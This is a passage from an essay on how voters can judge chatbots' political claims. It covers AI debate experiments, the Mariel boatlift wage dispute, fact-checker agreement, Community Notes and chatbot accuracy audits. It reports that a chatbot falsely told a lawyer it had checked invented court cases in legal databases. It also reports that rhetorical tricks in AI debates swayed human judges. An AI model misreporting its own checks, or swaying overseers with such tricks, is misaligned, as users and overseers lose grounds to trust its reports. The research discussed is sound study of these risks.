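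Debate was not cheap either, since a session took about 11 minutes, which costs $2.75 at $15 an hour. That is more than the cost of the ten-minute check that wasn't worth doing for the dishwasher part.

#### Judges who started with a false belief about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) avoided the problem of practised judges by showing each person only one session. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs.

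The researchers recruited people online and asked them to choose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They used the answers to sort people into those with a true general belief and those with a false one, and kept the groups roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. They either saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate these claims or questioned a single copy that argued for one of them, and then chose again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

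| Judges' general belief | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60.4 → 58.3 | 61.7 → 70.2 |
| False | 37.5 → 34.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| All | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

In the debates, 21% of judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% from right to wrong. With an adviser, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one. The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though they had become no more accurate.

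Debate improved accuracy more here than in the COVID-19 study, but the judges' final accuracy was lower. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and 57.6% from 92 people is within the range that guessing could produce. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be chance. The study does show fairly clearly that people who begin with a false belief can move towards the truth after reading a short exchange. At 600 words, each debate would take two or three minutes to read.

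A user might hope to save even that time by letting another AI do the judging. Carro and colleagues tried this with several weaker models, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges told to play people with particular beliefs, which reached 78.5%. But a user who relies on an AI judge's verdict is again trusting an AI without checking its answer.

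### From known answers to contested claims

Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answer, so they choose questions that have one. Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised subjects partly because these often lack an agreed truth. The COVID-19 claims come closer to politics, but scientific papers had settled the specific points, whatever the public thought.

When Rahman and colleagues collected sources for their debaters to cite, they easily found good ones for the true side, but often had to search unreliable websites for the false side. This gave the side defending the truth an advantage it would not have on many political questions. If two AIs debated immigration and wages, for example, both could cite respected economists.

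The results should carry over best to matters of record. If one debater misstates the number of foreign-born workers, the other can point to the table, and the voter can read it. A debate about causes might still help by showing her where economists disagree, but she would then have to judge which side has the better reply, and Levy's objection fully applies. Questions about values have no correct answer against which to score a verdict. A debate could still raise a consideration she had missed, such as the immigrants' own gains, and leave her to decide how much it matters, as Nguyen's good adviser does.

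The debaters may not be evenly matched on such questions. An earlier paper from Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), established which side AI models favoured on subjective questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, although raters who compared the arguments in pairs gave higher marks to the ones models had made against their own view. If a chatbot leans towards one side on immigration, that side may therefore tend to win the debates it stages, and the voter would have no way of knowing why.

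In both the COVID-19 and the science experiments, the two debaters were also copies of one model. They had an incentive to find each other's mistakes, but they had learned from the same text. If the model never learned about an important study, neither copy can mention it. So the two copies have little conditional independence in Goldman's sense, even when they argue against each other.

### Whether the better arguer wins

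Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debate rewards rhetorical skill. They used four detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon, faulty logic or *anchoring* (putting a favourable point early so that it influences how people judge what follows). The side using the trick was right half the time. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

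On average, a trick moved the verdict 8.6 percentage points (plausible range about 3 to 14) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for the second speaker instead.

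Liu and colleagues told the AIs to use the tricks and kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to the tricks, not that ordinary chatbots use them.

Khan and colleagues had reached a more hopeful result. They made their AIs more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. When the AIs debated each other, this made AI judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer benefited more. But when a single AI advised the judges, making it more persuasive made them less accurate.

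The two studies probably differ because their debaters had different material. Khan's debaters could produce genuine quotations from a text that the judge couldn't see, and more of these usually support the right answer. Liu's debaters worked from the same short story and could only emphasise different parts of it. Even there, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. They may have been better judges, but physical evidence is also harder to explain away than a suspect's motive. In a debate about wages, the closest equivalent is a figure that both sides accept. Where the economists disagree about method, there may be no such figure, and the voter would have to choose between two well-made arguments.

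## How much of a contested political claim can be checked at all

A debate between two AIs helps a voter most when it reaches a figure that both sides accept, so its usefulness in politics depends on how much of a political claim consists of such figures. The claim that immigration lowers the wages of native workers is a good example, because economists have argued for decades about a single episode that is relevant to it.

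### One boatlift, two answers

In 1980, Cuba's government let people leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 reached the United States within months. Many settled in Miami. Comparing cities to measure how immigration affects wages is usually difficult because immigrants often move to places where wages are already rising. The Mariel arrivals largely avoid this problem because they came when Castro opened the port.

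In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, Card (1990) used data from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey. The boatlift enlarged Miami's labour force by 7%, yet he found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had arrived earlier.

The Harvard economist George Borjas looked only at workers without a high-school diploma, who made up about a quarter of Miami's workforce, according to his paper *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*. The boatlift increased the number of workers by 8%, but the number without a diploma by almost 20%, so about five in eight of the new workers must have been dropouts. Borjas found that dropouts' wages fell by 10% to 30%. Dividing by 20 gives his estimate that wages fell 0.5% to 1.5% for each 1% increase in the number of dropouts.

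The two men used the same kind of survey data. Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, compared Miami with a weighted mixture of other cities, chosen to match how Miami's labour market had moved before the boatlift. They found no significant fall in dropouts' wages, and attributed Borjas's result to small samples with large measurement errors. In a second paper with the same main title as his first, Borjas (2016) replied that their "dropouts" included people aged 16 to 18, almost all of whom were still at school. He also objected that they had counted non-Cuban Hispanics, at least a third of whom were immigrants who had arrived in the 1980s.

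Two other economists, Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt, objected that around 1980 the survey began to reach more black men, who earned less on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that white dropouts earn $10 an hour and black dropouts $7. If the black share of the sample rises from 50% to 70%, the average falls from $8.50 to $7.90, or 7%, although nobody's pay has changed. In *Still More on Mariel*, Borjas defended his finding against this objection too, and repeated that dropouts' wages fell substantially after 1980 but had fully recovered by 1990.

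### What a voter could establish in ten minutes

| Part of the claim | What she could establish |
|---|---|
| The record: how many workers arrived | Card's 7% and Borjas's 8% nearly agree, and she can read both |
| The definition: who counts as a native worker | The answer changes with the group, so she should ask which one the chatbot means |
| The cause: what the arrivals did to wages | Respected economists disagree, with estimates from about zero to a 30% loss for dropouts |
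| The generalisation: from Miami in 1980 to immigration today | The evidence comes from one city and one sudden arrival |
| The values: whose wages matter, and against what gains | Nothing to look up, but she can find out which judgement an answer relies on |

She could not establish in ten minutes, or probably in ten weeks, whether 17-year-olds belong in the sample or which cities Miami should be compared with. But she would have good reason to reject a politician's claim that economists agree immigration has no effect on wages, or that immigration permanently ruined Miami's workers. Borjas's finding that wages recovered by 1990 is especially useful against the second claim, since he is the economist in this dispute who found the largest harm.

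The definition and the values also explain how advocates can draw opposite lessons from the same data. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours more immigration, repeated Borjas's analysis with small changes. It found the same drop for native-born men without a diploma, but a net wage gain for all native-born men with a high-school education or less. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, stressed that dropouts' wages fell to almost 40% below the trend in comparison cities.

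More invented numbers show how the result can depend on values. In one city, 25 dropouts each lose $30 a week and 50 high-school graduates each gain $20. The dropouts lose $750 in total and the graduates gain $1,000, so workers as a group are $250 better off. Someone who thinks a dollar matters twice as much to a dropout would count the loss as $1,500 and conclude that the same arrivals left workers worse off. A chatbot that reports "a net gain for less-educated workers" has counted every dollar equally. If its answer gives the loss and the gain separately, a voter can see this and weigh them for herself.

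### Whether opponents can judge each other

The economists who disagree on the causal question can at least judge one another by their work on other questions. Card thanked Borjas for comments in the 1989 draft of his study, and Borjas has called the study a classic. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that people who disagree about something like abortion usually can't judge each other this way.

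Elga starts from an easier case. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges of a close finish watch a horse race, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. Suppose the first friend were 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would have to conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that she should consider each of them equally likely to be right. He calls this the *equal weight view*.

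Elga denies the apparent implication that anyone with thoughtful friends on the other side should suspend judgement about nearly everything in politics. He says a person should ask how likely she and a friend who disagrees with her each were to be right, setting aside her own reasoning about the disputed question. If two friends get different answers to a multiplication problem, each can set her own answer aside and consider the other's record in arithmetic.

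Suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she ignores her own reasoning about it. If Ann set aside all these questions, Elga argues, too little of her moral outlook would remain for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Beth is in the same position with Ann.

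The equal weight view therefore does not force Ann to give way, but it gives her little help, because the people she regards as equally reliable on such questions will mostly be people who already agree with her. Nguyen's cognitive islands, where only people with good judgement can recognise it in others, raise much the same problem. Vavova (2014) similarly argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that the deeper a disagreement goes, the less reason either person has to think the other equally reliable. But she adds that some apparent moral disputes are really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, and the two sides can still look for evidence about those.

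*Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) objects that Ann has more evidence about Beth's moral judgement than Elga allows. Even people on opposite sides of politics share many moral beliefs, which gives each of them a reason independent of the dispute to trust the other's moral judgement. Ann presumably thinks Beth is right that cruelty is wrong and that parents should look after their children.

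Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* gives partisans a further reason for doubt. He lists nine claims that seem logically unrelated, on subjects such as carbon taxes, gun control, the minimum wage and affirmative action. In a survey of 406 Americans, answers to these claims were correlated, and one underlying factor explained 44% of the variation. A partisan who thinks her side is right on all nine must think that typical opponents are wrong on all nine, which would happen to someone guessing at random only once in 512 tries. A single mistake can cause many others, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets every calculation about landing there wrong, but Joshi can't find one that would lead people astray on guns, wages and marriage at once.

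I think the objections are stronger against dismissing opponents than against Elga's claim that opponents can't test each other. Agreement that cruelty is wrong is little evidence of who is better at hard cases, just as two people who can both add may differ greatly at calculus. Joshi gives Ann a reason to be less sure of her opinions as a whole, but he doesn't show her which ones are mistaken.

### How far professional fact-checkers agree

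Fact-checkers check political claims for a living, so how much they agree is some guide to how much of those claims anyone can check. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers attempt too much. They accused fact-checkers of treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and of rating predictions about events that had not yet happened. In their view, fact-checkers assume that facts are never open to interpretation, and so mistake real political disagreements for lies.

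Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly, and had not measured how common the bad practices were. In her own study, fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. This is Goldman's point about conditional independence, and it is fair. Uscinski also complained that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

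Later studies looked at more cases. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been examined by both. On those, the two agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements rated around "Half True" or "Mostly False".

An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives the overall agreement as a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

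kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two checkers would agree on half their ratings by chance but actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.26/0.5, or 0.52. Lim considered this well below the level social scientists accept when two people code the same material.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found a much more encouraging result for Snopes and PolitiFact. They used software to search more than 22,000 of the two sites' articles, published between 2016 and 2022, for claims that both had checked. The sites gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims it found, or 70%. The researchers then read the other 228.

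| Why the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| The two used different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One checked earlier, when the evidence was incomplete | 13 |
| They contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican politician, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could mean any American.

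Lee and colleagues don't count differences of focus as real disagreement, which is generous. When a post said that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes called it false, and PolitiFact called it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. A reader of either learns the main point, that salaries hadn't changed. On the wage claim, though, a difference of focus could decide the verdict, because a checker who looked at all workers might call it false and one who looked at dropouts might call it half true.

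The two studies also covered different material. Lim compared checks of politicians' statements, whereas Snopes handles many internet rumours, which are often plainly false. Fact-checkers also sometimes read one another's work, so their verdicts aren't fully independent. Three days after Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine "Unproven", PolitiFact rated it false and cited Snopes's article.

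*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) helps reconcile these results. It compares how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statements as president. The two outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

Part of the difficulty is statistical, because a claim at the end of a rating scale can be misjudged in only one direction, while a claim in the middle can be misjudged in either. But most of it comes from the claims themselves. A half-true statement often contains an accurate number and leaves out something relevant, and a checker has to decide how much the omission matters. At an event reported in the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality*, fact-checkers said that a hard number is among the easiest things to check, and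 advised asking academic experts or non-partisan bodies when there isn't one. When the cause of something is disputed, though, the experts may disagree with each other.

How much can be checked also depends on the subject. Marietta, Barker and Bowser's *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015) compared three fact-checkers on climate change, racism and the national debt. According to Lee and colleagues, all three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. *Fact-Checking in Journalism* (Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues, 2025) still lists causal relations among the deep-rooted problems of fact-checking.

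These problems also affect research that treats fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth, as Aslett and colleagues did in their search experiments. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad criticise the whole field for leaving decisions about what is true to third parties. Their criticism is weaker for a claim about a made-up famine than for a claim about wages.

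### What groups of laypeople can do

A reader who distrusts fact-checkers gains little from hearing that they agree. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) gives this as one reason to study ordinary people as checkers. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But political allies tend to make the same mistakes, so taking a majority within one party improves accuracy much less.

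Allen and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The laypeople read for a few seconds per article, mostly just the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average rating from about ten laypeople, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another. This is a modest standard, since the fact-checkers often disagreed.

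The accuracy came from averaging, so the result doesn't mean that any one of them could verify an article. A voter alone with a chatbot has no other people's judgments to average. Many of the flagged articles also had problems that were visible in the headline. Ten people reading a headline about Miami's wages would not settle the argument between Card and Borjas.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Other users rate each proposed note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software does this by predicting each rating as

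average rating + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. The software decides whether to show a note based only on the note's general helpfulness. Suppose 90 left-leaning users and 10 right-leaning users rate a note, and 80% of the left-leaning users and 20% of the right-leaning users approve. A simple vote would give 74% approval. The software would treat the note as having roughly 50% approval, halfway between the two groups' rates, and would probably not show it.

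Few notes pass this test. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 had never appeared. Among notes in English, the share that appeared fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. Many of the unpublished notes may have been poor or received too few ratings, so these figures don't measure disagreement alone.

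The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has fought X in court, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had proposed accurate Community Notes. X never showed an accurate note on 74% of them. The group chose the posts and judged the notes' accuracy itself, but the result fits the system's design, because a true correction can't win approval from both sides if one side dislikes it.

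A note that appears has therefore passed a hard test, so readers of any politics have some reason to believe it. They learn almost nothing when no note appears. More people will soon depend on such systems. According to *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), by April 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was piloting its own Community Notes in the United States and had limited its use of professional fact-checkers to other countries.

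### What would settle how large the checkable part is

None of these studies measures what share of a typical political question is checkable. Fact-checkers choose claims that look both doubtful and checkable, and Snopes and PolitiFact chose the same ones only about 6.5% of the time. Experiments tend to use questions with known answers, and Community Notes covers what its users notice.

A better study would start from a random sample of the political questions that people ask chatbots, which AI companies could supply with names removed. Researchers would split each answer into single statements, and coders from both parties would label each one as a matter of record, a causal judgement, a prediction or a value judgement. Partisans tend to see their own side's opinions as facts, so the study would also report how often coders from opposite parties agree on the labels. With 1,000 statements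 drawn independently, the estimated share of each type would be accurate to about three percentage points.

Laypeople would then get ten minutes to check each statement in a subset, including some that the researchers had altered to make them false. For statements of record, the score would be how often people accepted the true versions and rejected the altered ones. For causal claims, economists or other specialists chosen by both sides would first set out the range of defensible estimates, and a layperson would succeed by finding that range.

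The study would also need to identify which statements matter to the person's conclusion. An answer about immigration and wages might contain nine figures that anyone could look up and one causal estimate that the whole argument depends on. Counted by statement, that answer would be 90% checkable, but a voter who verified all nine figures might be no closer to knowing whether immigration had lowered anyone's pay.

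## Whether the signs of a reliable expert work for chatbots

A voter who can't check the causal estimate central to an answer has to rely on second-order checking, which means asking whether the chatbot usually gets such things right. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence for judging this, but he had in mind people, who hold opinions, answer rivals and build reputations. How well his evidence applies to chatbots depends partly on what a chatbot is doing when it answers.

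### Expert or reporter

A chatbot might be a putative expert, whose own knowledge is in question, or it might be more like a reporter who passes on what experts have said. Chatbots have much of the skill that Goldman requires of an expert, but philosophers disagree about whether they can have the beliefs he also requires. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Peter Graham examined an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that chatbots such as Claude have minds and can tell people things in the full sense. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) takes the opposite view, that a chatbot can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. When a student tells Magnus that they come from Vermont, by contrast, he assumes that they know this and are being sincere.

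Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can't testify because nobody can hold it responsible. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it and act accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, so the child doesn't really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if somebody accepts responsibility for it. A customer can believe a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, because the shop answers for the site. It is harder to say who answers for a chatbot's political claims, since OpenAI advises users to open the sources and check for themselves.

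In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) leave open whether AI systems have beliefs. They argue that what matters is whether a system reliably tracks the truth, so trust should rest largely on demonstrated competence and on whether people can test the system's claims. They work for Google, which makes Gemini.

Edward Mark, another speaker at the Irvine conference, treated chatbots as reporters. He argued that a user is justified in believing a chatbot's claim if four conditions hold:

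1. Somebody is an authority on the subject.
2. That authority has asserted the claim.
3. The chatbot reliably reports what the authority asserted.
4. The user has good reason to believe that it does.

A registration deadline can meet all four conditions, because the state election office sets the date and publishes it. The claim about immigration and wages fails an early one, because Card and Borjas are both authorities and they assert different things. Since economists disagree, a chatbot's answer that "most economists think" wages hardly fall has no authority behind it unless somebody has surveyed economists on that question.

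Most users probably don't think about any of this. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people in ordinary conversation treat chatbots as informants: they argue with them, get annoyed when they evade a question and cite them to other people. The paper's evidence is introspection and the way companies design chatbots, not a survey. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* avoids the dispute by modelling chatbots as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. A voter can do the same and ask whether each of Goldman's kinds of evidence would look any different if the chatbot were wrong.

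### Arguments and fluency

A chatbot's answers would read about equally well whether or not the chatbot was reliable. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) notes that citizens often take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs to go on. Magnus explains that this usually works with people, because someone who learns to talk like a physicist generally picks up some physics along the way, but a language model can learn the talk without the physics. In one test from the 2026 paper, researchers asked several models to write up a supposed discovery for a physics journal, and only one or two noticed that it required a neutron star heavier than such stars can be.

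Goldman's test of argument works no better. A chatbot replies to nearly everything within seconds, so it will almost never reveal that it is unreliable by leaving an objection unanswered, as Anderson's denier of evolution did.

Magnus thinks users should judge a claim by its content only to reject the ridiculous. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Popper and Lewis don't match the thesis's name, so a reader can spot the error without knowing any philosophy. But he thinks users shouldn't count a plausible answer in a chatbot's favour, because a chatbot's tone, unlike a person's, may not show whether it is guessing or reporting.

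### Agreement between chatbots

Magnus also thinks that someone who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than someone who asks once. He recalls two lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. But Mike Caulfield, who teaches the SIFT routine, says in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that he usually gets a better answer by telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He and Magnus can both be right, because a chatbot that searches again may find better pages, but a second answer that matches the first isn't independent confirmation.

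Asking a different company's chatbot might provide a useful second opinion if its errors are independent of the first chatbot's. Research suggests that they are only partly independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

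Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time on questions with four possible answers. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that each gets wrong half of the questions the other gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right 92% of the time, which makes it about four times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. The 60% comes from a study, while the other starting figures are assumptions.

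But the second chatbot still disagrees with 70% of the first one's mistakes, and with one in eight of its correct answers. A user who sees them disagree therefore learns only that at least one is wrong and that she should look further. On these numbers, Magnus's "little better" is too pessimistic.

The numbers suit questions with definite answers. Two chatbots asked about immigration and wages may agree only because they retrieved the same review article. The research on correlated errors also used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how similar chatbots' errors are on disputed questions.

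### Audits of voting information

Goldman's novice can also ask people who are able to judge expertise. For chatbots, these are mostly auditors, who ask many questions and grade the answers. In 2026 several groups did this for American politics, and their results depend heavily on what they asked.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, published one of the largest audits of voting information from chatbots, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions for each of ten states. In June they asked six chatbot models every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, which produced 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official rules.

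In English, 71% of these answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or another way of proving identity, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark, Meta's model, twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. The researchers picked some states because their rules were changing or under dispute, so a national sample would probably have produced fewer errors. They also asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

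States United's *AI and Elections* reports better results on accuracy. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers to voter questions contained a factual error. In early 2026, the group coded 402 more answers and found no errors. This is partly because Google changed its AI during the study to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be false. All 79 answers from one test set-up took this form. Some prose answers were also incomplete. When the group asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 89% of the time, and it mentioned a state election website in only 39% of all its answers.

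McQue reported worse results from a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran in October. About 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit says it got comparable results through the ordinary website. The Institute also used developer interfaces for five of the six models in its audit, so Anthropic's objection would apply there too. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that voters may see different answers.

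The three audits therefore put the share of wrong or outdated answers at zero, 12% and 14%. They used different questions, states and months, and States United didn't count incomplete answers as errors. The gap makes little difference to a voter, because all of these errors concern matters of record, and she can check any answer against her state's election website in a minute or two.

### Audits of contested claims

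Forum AI, the company whose findings on state-controlled sources Harbath cites, covered a much wider range of subjects. It put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, and experts judged the more than 12,000 answers. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

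The 90% for election answers is higher than the rates across all subjects would suggest. About 30% of all answers had a factual error, nearly a quarter weren't politically neutral and 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even using the 36% factual error rate for election answers, and assuming no answer had two of these faults, the total is only about 76%. Either the election answers were more biased than the rest, or the 90% includes milder faults. The 36% is more useful to a voter who wants to know whether the chatbot has its facts right.

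Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, in an online newspaper, reports errors in 26% of answers to questions unrelated to the day's news and in 44% of answers about breaking news. The error rate was lowest on prices and tariffs, at 27%, and reached 45% on Iran and war powers. In one answer, Claude attributed remarks about campaigning to a congressman who had died months earlier. The differences between subjects weaken a method that Magnus calls calibration, in which someone tests a source on topics she knows before trusting it on others, because a user who finds a chatbot accurate on tariffs has learned little about its answers on Iran.

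Chatbots did better with outright falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

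The Institute also asked five leading questions per state that repeated false or misleading claims about matters such as voting machines and noncitizen voters. The results were similar, with no model affirming such a claim more than 4% of the time in English. An AI model graded the answers, and analysts rechecked 5% of the grades by hand.

The chatbots handled famous falsehoods better than the paperwork for a mail ballot. NPR reports a likely reason. Morgan Wack, a researcher who has audited some of the same chatbots, found that they present inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Far more people have written about false claims of voting fraud than about a rule that one state changed in the spring.

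#### Grading against PolitiFact

The largest test of chatbots as political fact-checkers is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 older models, from 2024 and early 2025, on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for using each rating correctly and for finding all the claims that deserved it.

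Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking without help, and that reasoning models gained only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, while Google's models rarely cited anything relevant. The researchers then gave each model summaries of the six or so PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90.

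Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model that received the right summary could copy the rating, so the 0.90 shows only that models can find the matching article and use it, not that they can weigh evidence on a claim nobody has checked. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because Lim found that professional fact-checkers often disagree in the middle of such scales. Still, if a fact-checker has already examined a claim, a user will learn more from the fact-checker's article than from a chatbot's unaided verdict.

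None of these audits tests how well chatbots handle questions on which experts disagree. The audits grade chatbots against answers from PolitiFact's ratings, official election rules or NewsGuard's fact-checks, and no such answer exists for how the Mariel boatlift affected wages.

### Disputes about the auditors

People also disagree about who should do the grading. Just Facts, a research organisation that thinks most chatbots lean left, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions meant to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or the right, and put them to paid versions of four chatbots. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* reports that 74 of the 400 answers were wrong. One question asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The official answer is 0.19%, and all four chatbots chose "less than 1%".

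The question is fair, but a different auditor would have asked how many households struggle to afford enough food at some point in the year, and the answer would have been much larger. Both numbers are accurate, but they support different sides. The choice of questions determines which mistakes an audit can find, so the same chatbot could score well with one auditor and badly with the other.

The table shows how three auditors scored the same four chatbots, in percentages. Forum AI's column gives its accuracy scores. The Institute's column gives the share of answers to ordinary voting questions in English that were accurate and complete, and the last two columns give the share of Just Facts' questions that each chatbot answered correctly.

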